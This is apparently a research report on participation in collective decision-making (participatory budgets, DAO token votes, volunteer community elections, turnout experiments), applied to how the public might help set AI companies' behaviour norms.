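An online-only vote would probably have been smaller and more male, with very few older voters. The difference would be smaller than the table suggests, because some people who voted by post would have voted online if they had to. The postal ballots didn't put off young people. People under 30 cast 17% of the votes but made up less than 6% of the platform's registered users, although the two figures are several years apart. The main drawback of postal voting was that it was expensive, and a company without its users' home addresses couldn't use it.

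Madrid's 2019 local elections had far higher turnout than the 2017 vote and a smaller relative gap between districts. Turnout in the elections ranged from 58% in Usera, a working-class district, to 77% in Retiro, a richer one, which is 1.3 times as high. In the 2017 vote, it ranged from 5% in Usera to 10% in Centro, which is twice as high. The 2017 district figures average about 7% rather than 8%, probably because they use a different count of eligible residents, but this is unlikely to explain why the relative gap was larger in that vote.

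Iglesias Alonso and Barbeito Iglesias conclude that a district's social structure mattered more than its politics, because turnout was lowest in poorer districts, even where the party behind Decide Madrid was popular. The wealthy districts of Salamanca and Chamartín were exceptions. Their turnout in the local elections was 73% and 75%, but only about 6% voted in 2017. Both districts preferred the conservative opposition, which had criticized the platform, so party loyalty may have mattered more than the study concludes.

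Public meetings usually attract fewer people than online votes. Madrid's earlier participation exercises never drew more than about 6,000 people. In São Paulo, participation in the city budget rose from 2,097 people in 2019 to 12,354 in 2020, when the process moved to a new website, according to *Generative AI as a catalyst for democratic Innovation* (Sousa, Machado and Vaz, 2025). The website can't explain all of the increase, because the pandemic made meetings impossible that year and may have given people more time at home. The 2020 total was still only about 0.1% of São Paulo's population.

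Meetings can draw many more people than this when the stakes are high. Porto Alegre, the Brazilian city that invented participatory budgeting in 1989, attracted up to 40,000 participants a year in the late 1990s. That was about 3% of its population, similar to the best year of Madrid's largely online budget. Brazilian cities with participatory budgets often let residents decide 5–15% of municipal spending, whereas Madrid offered about 2%. This suggests that the amount of money at stake can matter as much as how easy it is to take part.

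The meetings were skewed too. Sousa and colleagues report that community leaders were overrepresented and the most marginalized residents underrepresented, but that the process still gave poorer people more of a voice than traditional politics did. Moving a process online does not necessarily make it less representative. People no longer have to travel and spend an evening in a hall, but there is also no neighborhood organizer persuading them to take part. In 2023, Brazil's government used both a website and in-person outreach to consult about 1.5 million people, less than 1% of the population, on its national plan.

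### Changed opinions or changed participants?

The results of an open consultation can shift because people have changed their minds or because different people have responded. Suppose 30% of a city's residents want to cut police funding, and a police killing makes them nine times as likely as everyone else to respond to a survey on the city's website. Support for cuts will appear to rise from 30% to 79%, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

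Something like this could have happened in Austin, Texas. On 1 May 2020 the city opened an online exercise in which residents could redistribute its $1.1 billion general fund among 11 services, such as police and ambulances. They could not cut any service by more than 5%, and the total had to stay the same. On 25 May, a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd. Responses in Austin rose from fewer than 100 a day, often far fewer, to more than 1,000 a day in the first week of June. The new responses overwhelmingly favored cutting the police budget. The city probably received more responses that week than in the rest of the two-month exercise.

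Gelauff and Goel (2024), in *Opinion Change or Differential Turnout*, tried to work out which explanation was right. They found that the shift was far larger than any they saw during 14 participatory budget elections on the same software, and that changes in the respondents' demographics were too small to explain it. This rules out some simple explanations, such as an influx of young people, but not the one in the example above. If supporters of cuts became more likely to respond within every age and racial group, the results could change greatly while the demographics stayed the same.

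A second exercise, in 2021, provides better evidence. The surge had passed, and the 1,237 respondents resembled those from before Floyd's death, but support for further cuts persisted. A follow-up survey asked participants whether their views on police funding had changed over the previous two years, and their answers also pointed to a real shift. Gelauff and Goel concluded that the 2020 result reflected a change in opinion, not just a temporary change in turnout.

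Some people probably did change their minds, but the evidence can't show how many. The 2021 respondents were also self-selected, and people who discovered the exercise during the protests may have been more likely to come back. The follow-up survey asked people to recall their earlier opinions, and people often remember their old opinions as closer to their new ones, which would hide some of the change. Surveying the same randomly chosen residents before and after May 2020 would have shown how many changed their minds, but nobody could have known in advance that this would be needed.

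City leaders had to act before any of this evidence existed. The budget that combined the 2020 responses cut police funding by 3%, and the city announced a 2.5% cut ($11 million). The council then moved more money away from public safety, but reversed most of that in 2021 after the state penalized cities that cut their police budgets.

An AI company would have the same difficulty if a scandal broke while it was collecting comments on its model's rules. Gelauff and Goel note that organizers can weight responses when an exercise is only advisory, so the company could weight the comments by age, sex and country. But weighting would correct the result only if respondents held the same views as non-respondents of the same age, sex and country, which is least likely during a scandal.

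## Voting records of blockchain organizations and volunteer communities

DAOs vote far more often than platforms and cities do. In the best-known ones, less than a tenth of all tokens were used in the average vote, and the voters were a tiny fraction of the token holders. Turnout was this low even though many DAO decisions take effect automatically and a bad one can cost members money, which suggests that high stakes aren't enough to make people vote. Some volunteer communities report much higher turnout, largely because they let fewer people vote.

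### How a token vote works

Uniswap, an exchange where people trade cryptocurrencies without a broker, gave many of its tokens to its team, investors and early users. Anyone can now buy them. Falk, Pathan and colleagues (2024), in *Blockchain Governance*, and Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs*, describe a process that runs roughly as follows:

1. A holder delegates tokens to an account, which can be the holder's own or somebody else's. Undelegated tokens can't vote. The account that receives them is called a delegate, and the holder can switch to another delegate at any time.
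2. Someone tests an idea in a free poll held off the blockchain. The result isn't binding.
3. A delegate with at least 2.5 million tokens submits a formal proposal.
4. Delegates have seven days to vote. Each vote is a blockchain transaction, so it costs a fee, and everyone can see the running tally.
5. The proposal passes if "yes" votes outnumber "no" votes and reach a quorum of 40 million tokens, or 4% of the total.
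6. A smart contract carries out the decision, in many DAOs after a delay of one to three days that lets unhappy holders sell first.

This is an approval quorum, because only "yes" votes count towards it. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of rule in nearly all of the 48 large DAOs it examined.

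### Holders, delegates and tokens

*Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer, 2022) studied Uniswap and Compound, a service for lending and borrowing cryptocurrency. The table gives figures for 1 March 2022. The percentages of delegates and holders are calculated from the paper's counts.

| | Compound | Uniswap |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts holding tokens | 188,198 | 306,580 |
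| Delegates | 1,766 | 5,784 |
| Delegates voting on a typical recent proposal | About 20 | Under 100 |
| Voters as a share of delegates | 1% | Under 2% |
| Voters as a share of holders | 0.01% | 0.03% at most |
| Average share of all tokens voting | Under 10% | Under 10% |

Turnout was therefore up to a thousand times higher when measured in tokens than when measured in holders. It is higher still as a share of delegated tokens, because most tokens have never been delegated. By that measure, Feichtinger and colleagues put average turnout at 32% for Compound and 21% for Uniswap up to January 2023, and *On Fairness Concerns in the Blockchain Ecosystem* (2024) reports 33% for Compound. These Compound figures are consistent with a turnout of less than a tenth of all its tokens.

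Counting voters can understate participation when people delegate their votes, since one delegate may vote for thousands of people. At ENS, which gives readable names to blockchain addresses, about 60% of token holders were represented in the average vote, either directly or through a delegate. ENS had given away tokens on condition that recipients chose a delegate. But many of these delegates never voted, and only 39% of delegated tokens were used in the average vote.

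High turnout can also come from very few voters. Strike, another lending service, had 9,931 holders and average turnout of 62% of delegated tokens. Feichtinger and colleagues found that a single account cast every vote after the first few proposals. It voted with 131,000 tokens, just above the quorum of 130,000.

Falk and colleagues compared four DAOs up to December 2022:

| DAO | Average number of voters | Average share of all tokens voting | Quorum |
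|---|---|---|---|
| Aave | 122 | 3.2% | 2% or 20%, depending on the proposal |
| Compound | 72 | 7.7% | 4% |
| Lido | 6.5 | 5.6% | 5% |
| Uniswap | 773 | 4.6% | 4% |

Six or seven voters cast a larger share of Lido's tokens than 773 voters cast of Uniswap's. At all four DAOs, the three or four largest voters together could have decided most votes.

Turnout at Lido and Uniswap was only just above the quorum. Large holders may have voted only until a proposal had enough support, or the founders may have chosen quorums that they knew a few large holders could meet. In either case, meeting the quorum is a poor measure of how many people support a proposal.

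### Has turnout improved since 2022?

More recent figures aren't encouraging. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, measured how many tokens could be used to vote on 1 September 2025. In the 36 DAOs that required holders to register their tokens (at Uniswap and Compound, by delegating them), an average of 21% of the tokens in holders' hands were registered. For Uniswap the figure was about 19% of all tokens, almost the same as the roughly 20% that Fritsch and colleagues found in 2022. Even if every registered token had been used to vote, about four fifths of Uniswap's tokens would have gone unused.

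This is partly because many people keep their tokens on exchanges or lend them out, and those services generally don't pass on the right to vote. When Binance, the largest exchange, registered its customers' Uniswap tokens in 2022, a public outcry made it withdraw, and it said the registration had been a mistake. Pahari and colleagues argue that exchanges should let customers vote their own tokens, as some stockbrokers do with shares.

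Exchanges held a little over 10% of tokens on average, and trading and lending programs held another 3.5%. Leaving these out of the denominator raises the average registration rate from 21% to only about 24%. Most unregistered tokens belong to people who could register but haven't.

DL News reported on a study of six DAOs in 2025, including Aave, Lido and Uniswap. It said that median voter participation fell at every one except Lido, which had introduced new rules, but the number of votes cast rose at all six. Fewer people were voting, but with more tokens, which suggests that holders were handing their votes to professional delegates. Counting only tokens would have made this look like an improvement.

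Company shareholders, like DAO members, get votes in proportion to their holdings. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese et al., 2025) cites research that put average participation at 6.3% in DAOs and 70–80% in traditional corporations. So weighting votes by wealth can't by itself explain why DAO turnout is low. A more likely explanation for the difference is that large institutions own many shares and employ people to vote them.

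### Fees, large holdings and fatigue

*On Fairness Concerns in the Blockchain Ecosystem* puts the average cost of a vote at Compound at $7.88. A member with $100 of tokens would pay about 8% of her investment to vote once, while the same fee would be negligible for a fund with $10 million of tokens. Reviewing earlier research in *Strategic Vote Timing in Online Elections With Public Tallies*, Yaish, Abramova and Böhme (2024) report that turnout falls as fees rise and that people with larger holdings are more likely to vote repeatedly.

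The calculus of voting predicts that large holders will vote more even without fees, because they have more to gain and are far more likely to decide the outcome. Fritsch and colleagues found one Compound delegate who could have reversed the results of five of the nine votes they took part in. But Uniswap's second-largest delegate, with almost 12.8 million tokens, had never voted.

Large delegates also rarely overruled small ones. Fritsch and colleagues put the delegates who together held 90% of the voting power in one group and the rest in another, and the two groups disagreed on only 6 of 84 Compound proposals. This somewhat eases the concern about control by the rich. But the small delegates had also chosen to take part, so we can't infer from their agreement what the holders who never delegated would have wanted.

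The evidence that voter fatigue lowers turnout is weaker. Balietti and colleagues list it among the causes, and people plausibly tire of reading technical proposals. But if too many votes were the main problem, fewer votes should help. At the six DAOs in the DL News report, the number of proposals fell by 60% to 90% in a year, and participation mostly fell too. Both declines could reflect falling interest in DAOs. ForkLog (2026), a cryptocurrency news site, describes a growing number of DAOs that have suspended governance altogether.

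The Internet Computer, a blockchain with its own standard system for DAOs, provides a counterexample. *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) found that about 64% of voting power took part in the average vote there, more than when the DAOs launched, even though the busiest handled 40–55 proposals a month. Frequent votes therefore needn't reduce token turnout. But a few diligent large holders could account for much of that voting power, so finding out whether ordinary members get tired of voting would require following the same people from vote to vote.

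### What happened when DAOs changed the rules

Half of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues examined hold their main votes off the blockchain, where voting is free. Uniswap uses both methods, and its free polls attract more voters than its formal votes, but those voters hold fewer tokens in total. The fee for formal votes evidently keeps some small holders away. But the polls aren't binding, so large holders have less reason to vote in them, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the fee from the effect of the vote's importance. Free votes also rely on trusted people to carry out the result, and those people can refuse.

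Free voting isn't enough to produce high turnout, since Facebook's votes were free and turnout was still low. Even people who hold very few tokens sometimes vote despite a fee. Fritsch and colleagues counted 1,660 votes on Uniswap's first ten proposals, an average of 166 per proposal. Falk and colleagues, whose data run to the end of 2022, give an average of 773 for 29 proposals. If both counted the same way, the later 19 proposals must have averaged about 1,100 voters.

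The number of votes cast at Uniswap may overstate people's interest in governing it. Feichtinger and colleagues found that 88% of all votes came from accounts with fewer than ten tokens, and 47% from accounts with less than one. Some of these voters may have paid more to vote than their tokens were worth, possibly because they hoped for a reward. Crypto projects sometimes give free tokens to active accounts, so people set up many accounts and make each one look active. Feichtinger and colleagues traced a burst of Uniswap delegations in late 2022 to new accounts that they suspected were set up for this purpose.

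At ENS, almost 30% of the votes on an average day came from accounts with no voting power, probably because their owners didn't realize they had to delegate tokens to themselves first. A clearer website would presumably have turned some of these into votes that counted, at very little cost.

Paying people to participate doesn't reliably increase participation, and it can concentrate voting power. Curve, another exchange, shares its profits with people who lock up their tokens for up to four years, and gives them votes in proportion to the amount and the time. About 38% of Curve's tokens are locked, well above the average registration rate. But many holders wanted the income without the four-year wait, so they gave their tokens to an intermediary called Convex, which locks them, passes on most of the profits and keeps the votes. Pahari and colleagues found that Convex controlled 53% of Curve's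 voting power. Angle, a smaller DAO, offered similar rewards, but holders had locked less than 2% of its tokens. Tan and colleagues consider rewarding voting without creating perverse incentives an unsolved problem.

Delegation lets busy people have some influence without studying each proposal, but it usually concentrates power. At Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, the ten largest delegates had a share of the votes 19.5 percentage points higher than the ten largest token holders would have had if everyone had voted directly. In about 40% of DAOs that allow delegation, delegation made almost no difference. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) partly attributes the concentration to websites that let holders sort delegates by voting power or number of supporters but give them little help in finding one who shares their views. Holders are then likely to choose someone already powerful.

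### How a small group won a vote at Compound

In July 2024 a group of investors used Compound's voting rules to pass a proposal to move some of its reserves into a vault they controlled. Balietti and colleagues identify the group's leader as a large investor known as "Humpy". Pahari and colleagues reconstructed the vote from blockchain records.

Over four months, a group of 29 accounts obtained about 564,000 tokens through exchanges and borrowed another 118,000 from Compound itself. Members discussing the threat on Compound's forum thought the group had around 325,000 tokens, less than half the actual total.

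The group's first two proposals failed, and fewer people voted against each new attempt. On the third, the group waited until voting was nearly over. With 34 minutes left, the proposal had only about 119,000 "yes" votes, far below the usual quorum of 400,000. Supporters then cast another 563,591, the last of them eight minutes before voting closed. The proposal passed with 682,191 votes, a margin of less than 50,000.

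Opponents had good reason to think they needn't vote. They had already won twice, and the public tally showed the proposal failing. Each vote also carried a fee. In Yaish and colleagues' model of this problem, people who can see the tally and must pay to vote abstain when they think the result is settled, and their opponents gain by voting late.

Low turnout let the proposal win with less than 7% of Compound's tokens. But turnout wasn't low by Compound's standards. Votes for and against made up at least 13% of all tokens, compared with an average of 7.7% in the earlier study by Falk and colleagues, so a turnout quorum of 10% would not have stopped the proposal.

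Most of the community called the investors' actions an attack. The investors could reply that they bought their tokens openly on the market and followed the rules, which is how a system of one vote per token is supposed to work. Compound's members later voted to give a trusted group the power to veto proposals.

Other DAOs have tried less drastic protections. Angle, Origin and Frax extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late, and Lido accepts only "no" votes on the last day. Either rule would probably have stopped the Compound group by giving opponents time to respond. Vetoes have a better record, though. Pahari and colleagues count ten attacks in which someone acquired enough tokens to try to win a vote, and the five that failed all did so because a trusted person or group could block the result. The drawback is that whoever holds a veto can also use it to block the result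 of an honest vote.

### Communities of committed members

Volunteer communities usually give each member one vote, and many report much higher turnout than Facebook's, from 8% at Server Fault to nearly 28% at the Organization for Transformative Works (OTW) in 2023.

Both of these communities limit who can vote. OTW's electorate is the roughly 15,000 members who support the organization, not everyone who reads its fan-fiction archive. The archive has several million registered accounts. If it had five million, the 3,415 people who voted in 2024 would be 0.07% of them, the same as Facebook's turnout in December 2012, and the fans' advantage would disappear.

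The same calculation works in reverse. Facebook could have reported much higher turnout from the same 668,872 votes by allowing fewer people to vote:

| Who may vote | Number of people | Highest possible turnout |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 1.01 billion | 0.07% |
| The most active 10% | 101 million | 0.7% |
| The most active 1% | 10.1 million | 6.6% |
| The most active 0.3% | 3 million | 22% |

These figures are maximums because they assume that everyone who voted would have been eligible. In practice, some voters would have been less active users who lost their vote. If only 1% of users had been eligible, Facebook's turnout could at best have come close to Server Fault's 8%, and would still have been well below OTW's in 2024. Differences in who is eligible to vote could therefore explain most, perhaps all, of the gap in turnout between a mass platform and a volunteer community.

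Debian and Wikimedia similarly restrict who can vote. Debian is a free operating system built by volunteers, who elect a project leader every year. Only contributors accepted as members can vote, and a few hundred of the roughly one thousand members usually do. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, lets the community vote for some of its board members, but ordinary editors must have made a minimum number of edits, some of them recently. In recent board elections, tens of thousands of people were eligible, a small fraction of Wikipedia's readers, and several thousand voted. Fewer voted on how to enforce the foundation's Universal Code of Conduct, even though it applies to every editor.

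Committed members may be more willing to vote not only because they feel more of a duty to, but also because they may know the candidates from years of working together and so need to read much less to cast an informed vote. Each vote is also more likely to matter in a small electorate, but size can't be the deciding factor, because Server Fault had only about a quarter as many eligible voters as OTW and much lower turnout. Despite these advantages, OTW's turnout fell by nearly half between 2023 and 2025.

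The type of restriction also matters. Counting only Compound's delegates instead of all its token holders raises turnout about a hundredfold, but only to 1%. ENS required people to choose a delegate before they could collect free tokens, and many of the resulting delegates never voted. Becoming a delegate required little and could even be profitable, so it was a poor sign of commitment compared with years of work on Debian.

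Debian also sets its turnout threshold more sensibly than Facebook did. Its quorum is one and a half times the square root of the number of eligible voters, or about 47 votes for 1,000 developers, so it grows much more slowly than the membership. For Facebook's 1.01 billion users, the same formula would have required about 48,000 votes instead of 303 million.

When the electorate is restricted, the people left out still have to live with the rules. This is tolerable when they are mostly casual readers and the vote is about who should run a charity. It would be harder to justify for a rule on what a chatbot may tell people about medication, because the patients affected are unlikely to be among the company's most active users.

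## Experiments on raising participation

Restricting the electorate raises the turnout rate without adding voters. Voting records can't easily show what would bring more people in, because the subject of a vote, its publicity and its rules tend to change together. Experiments can isolate one change at a time, and so can natural experiments, in which a law or a staggered reform creates roughly the comparison a researcher would have set up. In terms of the calculus of voting, the changes studied made voting easier or more satisfying, or attached a separate reward to it. Nearly all of the studies concern public elections, petitions or film ratings, so applying them to votes on a platform's rules takes some guesswork.

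### Making the ballot easier to cast

Internet voting replaces a trip to the polling station with a few minutes at a screen. If the effort of casting a ballot were the reason people don't vote, internet voting should raise turnout a lot.

Municipalities in Ontario, Canada, decide for themselves whether to offer internet voting. Goodman and Stokes, in *Reducing the Cost of Voting*, collected turnout figures for the 98 that had used it at least once, covering five rounds of local elections from 2000 to 2014. The municipalities adopted it in different years, so they could compare places that had just switched with places that hadn't yet. Internet voting raised turnout by an estimated 3.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about three points. Since 43% of citizens usually voted, that meant 8% more voters. After allowing for postal voting, which 39 of the municipalities had adopted before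 internet voting, the estimate rose to about seven points.

Most people who voted online would have voted anyway. In 2014, 63% of voters in the areas that offered internet voting used it. If turnout there was about 46.5%, just under 30% of the electorate voted online, and the new voters, 3.5% of the electorate, made up only about one in eight of them. Online voters were also unlike the people who usually don't vote. Goodman and Stokes cite research in which the average internet voter in Ontario was 53, had some university education and voted habitually.

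Competition raised turnout more than convenience did. In the same data, moving from an uncontested mayoral race to the closest possible one raised turnout by 12.4 points. That fits the calculus of voting, although an uncontested race also gives people nothing to decide.

Switzerland provides a cleaner test of whether internet voting raises turnout. Federal law capped it at 20% of a canton's voters in national referendums (30% from 2012), so Geneva offered it in 20 of its 45 municipalities and Zurich in 13 of 171. Germann and Serdült, in *Internet Voting and Turnout*, compared how turnout changed in municipalities with and without it, all voting on the same questions on the same days. The estimated effects were −0.04 percentage points in Geneva and −0.6 in Zurich. The margins of error rule out an increase of much more than about half a point in either canton.

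Internet voting probably had little effect on turnout because Swiss voters already had a convenient alternative. Both cantons had been mailing ballots to every voter since the mid-1990s, and about 80% of Geneva's votes still came by post after internet voting became available. For most people, voting online only saved a trip to the mailbox. The effect was also close to zero among Geneva's voters under 35, the group one might expect to like it most.

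Estonia has offered internet voting nationwide since 2005, so researchers can't compare regions that have it with regions that don't. Germann and Serdült report that one study found no effect on turnout in the 2007 national election, while another estimated an increase of 2.6 points in the 2009 local elections. The second study relied on asking voters whether internet voting had made them more likely to take part, and people are poor judges of that.

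*The impact of remote Internet voting* (2026) uses surveys taken after six Estonian elections between 2009 and 2023, which asked how long the round trip to the polling station took or would have taken. The average was 25 minutes for paper voters, 38 for online voters and 37 for non-voters. In the study's model, doubling the reported travel time is associated with turnout about 3.5 percentage points lower and, among those who vote, a probability of voting online about 10 points higher. Travel time therefore seems to affect how people vote more than whether they vote.

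Even the 3.5 points may overstate the effect of travel. Everyone in these surveys could have voted from home, so a long trip shouldn't have kept many people away. The study acknowledges that some non-voters may have exaggerated how long the trip was as an excuse.

Internet voting helps people who would find it very difficult to vote another way. Germann (2021), in *Internet voting increases expatriate voter turnout*, found that it raised turnout among Swiss citizens living abroad, though they still voted at much lower rates than those at home.

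Platforms already have most of this gain. Facebook's users could vote without leaving the site, and reading the documents took far longer than casting the ballot. A platform can still avoid adding obstacles. In Ontario, the share of voters who used the internet was 38 points higher where they didn't have to register for it first, though this is again mostly evidence about how people vote rather than whether they do. AI agents that read proposals for their users would save them much more effort.

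### Telling people that their friends have voted

Facebook tested social pressure on a huge scale on 2 November 2010, the day of the American congressional elections. As Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, describe it, the site randomly divided the 61 million American adults who logged on that day into three groups:

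- About 98% saw a message at the top of their news feed. It urged them to vote, linked to polling places, counted the users who had reported voting and had an "I Voted" button. It also showed up to six pictures of friends who had clicked the button.
- About 1% saw the same message without the pictures.
- About 1% saw no message.

The researchers then checked 6.3 million users against public voting records. People who saw the message with their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no message. The message without faces had an estimated effect of zero, but the groups were small enough that the study could have missed an effect of half a percentage point.

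The message also affected people's friends. For each close friend who received it, a user was about 0.22 percentage points more likely to vote. Bond and colleagues defined close friends as those who interacted most on the site, and the average user had about ten. Messages to other Facebook friends had no detectable effect on a user's actual voting. Bond and colleagues estimated that the message produced 60,000 extra votes directly and 280,000 through close friends. The total of 340,000 was only 0.14% of the voting-age population.

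A larger repeat during the 2012 presidential election produced a weaker result. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, matched 15 million users to voting records. Turnout was 74.08% among users assigned both a banner and news-feed posts about friends who had voted, and 73.91% among those assigned neither. That 0.17-point gap could easily be chance, but after adjusting for voting in 2010, Jones and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.24 points, with a range of 0.03 to 0.44. They attributed about 270,000 extra votes to the experiment, two thirds of them through friends.

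The results of the two experiments are similar enough to suggest a real but very small effect. An earlier message might work better, since some of the people who saw the message had already voted or had logged on too late to vote. However, both experiments took place during national elections, in which most people already think they ought to vote. Showing people their friends' faces can remind them of that duty, but it is less clear that it can make them feel a duty to vote on a website's terms of service.

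The method also depends on users having friends who have voted. The average user in the 2010 experiment had 149 Facebook friends. At the 0.07% turnout of Facebook's last governance vote, a user with that many friends would have had an average of 0.1 friends who voted. At most about one user in ten could therefore have seen a voting friend's face, and fewer than one in a hundred would have had a close friend who voted. The true figures were probably even lower, because friends tend to resemble each other and so voters were probably clustered in the same social circles.

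### Telling people how many others have joined in

An organizer can instead publish the number of people who have already taken part. *Social information and political participation on the internet* (Hale, 2017) summarizes a field experiment by Margetts, John, Escher and Reissfelder in which people could sign petitions and donate to causes. Some of them saw this number, while a control group did not. The number had the strongest effect when it was over a million. People signed 66.7% of petitions shown with high numbers, which was 4.2% more than in the control group.

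This is a modest gain among people who had agreed to take part in an experiment and were already looking at a petition. It is also hard to copy, because an organizer who can truthfully say that a million people have voted already has more voters than any of Facebook's three votes drew.

Popularity figures may also move people from one cause to another without bringing in anyone new. In *How digital design shapes political participation*, Hale, John and colleagues (2018) found that adding a list of trending petitions to the home page of the British government's petition site didn't raise the total number of signatures per day. The most popular petitions gained at the expense of the others. On a site like Decide Madrid, where thousands of proposals compete for support, a trending list might help a few reach the threshold. It wouldn't necessarily attract more residents, and proposals that started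 early or had an organized group behind them would benefit most.

### Telling people what is normal

By far the largest proportional effect comes from MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by a research group at the University of Minnesota. Each rating a user gives improves that user's own recommendations and also helps other people.

In 2005, researchers randomly assigned 398 MovieLens users to receive one of three newsletters. One told users how many films they had rated and how this compared with the median for people who joined around the same time. The second compared the benefit they got from the site with what other users got. The third, a control, gave users only their own figures. All three had links for rating films, correcting the film database and inviting a friend.

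Over the next month, users who learned they were below the median rated 530% more films than before, while those who learned they were above it rated 62% fewer, so both groups moved towards what they now believed was normal.

This should reduce the concentration of activity, but it may not increase the total. Suppose one user rates two films a month and another rates 20. If they respond like the users in the experiment, the first will rate about 13 and the second about eight, so their combined total will fall below 22. An organizer could avoid the loss by telling only the less active members.

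By contrast, users who learned from the newsletter about benefits that they got more out of the site than average mainly responded by doing things that helped others. A platform might therefore get better results from its heaviest users by reminding them how much they gain from the site than by telling them how much more they do than everyone else.

These striking numbers come from a small group of enthusiasts. The researchers emailed 1,966 people who had logged on in the past year and had rated at least 30 films. Only 398 agreed to take part, and they had rated more films than those who didn't. The experiment followed participants for only a month, and it showed how to get more work out of active members but not how to recruit inactive ones.

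Telling members how much participation is normal would probably backfire in a platform vote. When turnout is 0.07%, the median member has cast no votes, so non-voters would learn from an accurate message that they are typical.

### Payment, compulsion and visible results

Paying people to take part is the most direct way to make up for the low value of a single vote. The MovieLens researchers offered a prize draw worth $300 in total, and 20% of the people they emailed joined the study. This rate was about 300 times the turnout in Facebook's last vote, and the prizes cost less than a dollar per participant. But the researchers invited only active users and offered all of them the draw, so the response doesn't show how many would have joined without it.

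Payment doesn't necessarily make participation more equal. It helped only moderately in online discussions, and in DAOs it has concentrated votes. A flat payment should appeal most to people with little money, who are often underrepresented, but they still have to see the invitation and trust it.

Compulsory voting penalizes people for staying at home, usually with a fine. Goodman and Stokes cite estimates that it raises turnout by 7 to 16 percentage points in advanced democracies, more than any other reform they discuss. These estimates largely come from comparing countries, so they are weaker evidence than a randomized experiment. Compulsory voting is also more likely to change who votes than making voting more convenient, because it reaches people who have no interest in the election.

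Visible results should raise participation by persuading people that their votes matter. The contrast between Finland's initiatives and Madrid's proposals fits this idea but doesn't prove it. A platform could easily test it by telling a random half of its past commenters which rules changed because of their comments, then counting how many in each half comment on the next draft. The platform should also record whether each commenter got what they wanted, since people who see that they lost may be less likely to return.

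Reassuring people about the voting process doesn't always raise turnout. Two earlier experiments found that mailings about ballot secrecy raised turnout among recently registered people who hadn't voted. *The effect on turnout of campaign mobilization messages addressing ballot secrecy concerns* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2017) found no effect from similar mailings in Mississippi in 2014, where turnout was unusually low. When turnout is low, people may be staying away for reasons that mailings can't address.

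### Could any of this reach 30%?

In December 2012, 668,872 of Facebook's 1.01 billion users voted, and the result would have been binding if about 303 million had. Two simple ways to apply the measured effects to that vote are to add the same number of percentage points to its turnout and to multiply its turnout by the same factor.

| Change | Measured effect | Facebook's turnout if it adds the same points | Facebook's turnout if it multiplies by the same factor |
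|---|---|---|---|
| Internet voting in Ontario | 43% to 46.5% | 3.6% | 0.07% |
| Internet voting, allowing for postal voting | 43% to about 50% | 7.3% | 0.08% |
| Friends' faces in 2010, including the effect on close friends | About 2.2 points, when national turnout was 38% | 2.3% | 0.07% |
| Compulsory voting, highest estimate | 16 points, here assumed to start from 70% | 16.1% | 0.08% |
| Telling below-median users the median | 6.3 times as many ratings | Not applicable | 0.42% |

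None of these reaches 30%. Even adding together the points from the larger internet-voting estimate, friends' faces and compulsory voting gives only 25.5%.

The figures in the points column are also far too high to expect from anything voluntary. In Facebook's December vote, an extra 2.2 points would have meant 22 million more voters, 33 times as many as actually voted. Facebook's own emails are a better guide to the effect of a message when turnout is this low. Even if they caused the whole increase between the June and December votes, they added only about 0.03 points.

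Multiplication is probably more accurate, though it isn't a fixed rule. Goodman and Stokes note that postal voting, for example, has larger effects in elections with low turnout. Even the largest multiplier in the table would have produced 4.2 million voters, about one seventieth of the number required. That figure also depends on people who have never voted responding like film enthusiasts who had already rated at least 30 films.

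Facebook could have tried paying people to vote. At 25 cents for the minute it takes, paying 303 million people would cost about $76 million per vote. Paying them at the same rate to read for twenty minutes beforehand would raise the bill to $1.6 billion, and the company couldn't check that they had read anything. Payment would also attract people with several accounts. In the 2012 experiment, Facebook had 254 million accounts whose owners said they were adults living in the United States, though the country had only about 236 million people of voting age two years earlier.

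Compulsion is the one method that could plausibly work, because a platform can enforce it more easily than a government can. Facebook or a chatbot company could refuse to open the next page until the user voted, and turnout among active users would pass 30% within days. But users would have no more reason to read the proposals, and many would click whichever answer was fastest. The company could add a "no opinion" button to filter out those answers. If most people pressed it, the company would have to decide whether those users counted towards the 30%.

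## What ordinary users know and care about in AI behavior norms

Under the theory of rational ignorance, people can worry a great deal about AI and still never read the rules a company writes for its model. To check whether this describes real users, we need to distinguish between their concern about AI in general, their awareness that companies write behavior norms, and their willingness to spend time on those norms. Surveys often measure concern, but hardly anyone has measured awareness or willingness. The best evidence on awareness and willingness comes from how people treat similar documents and from the few occasions when a change in a model made users angry.

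### Concern about AI

In November and December 2025, Anthropic (2026) had the polling company YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over. The most common worry was job loss, at 64%, followed by cognitive dependency (people losing the ability to think for themselves) at 56% and misinformation at 52%.

These figures measure concern prompted by a list of 20 possible harms. Respondents flagged each harm that concerned them personally and rated how worried they were, and the figures count anyone who was at least "somewhat worried". Ticking a box takes little effort, and respondents could tick all 20. Every harm on the list worried at least a quarter of Americans.

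A list of harms can't measure salience, because respondents don't have to think of the issues themselves. Someone who would never have brought up AI can still honestly tick "job loss" on a list. A pollster could instead ask an open question, such as "What worries you most at the moment?", and see how many people mention AI rather than, say, rent or illness. Job loss was also among the top fears in Anthropic's interviews with 80,508 Claude users, so the list didn't create the worry, but the interviews don't measure salience either, because those users had agreed to talk about AI.

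The concerns people report when asked can also be a poor guide to their own circumstances. About a fifth of those worried about dependency expected significant disruption if AI became unavailable the next day, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried. These figures imply that about 26% of Americans expected such disruption, and that more than half of those who expected it hadn't said they were worried about dependency.

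Behavior norms can do little about job loss, the most common worry, because no rule for a chatbot would stop an employer from replacing staff with software. They could do more about misinformation and dependency. For example, a company could set its model to flag uncertain answers, or to have students attempt a problem before it gives the answer.

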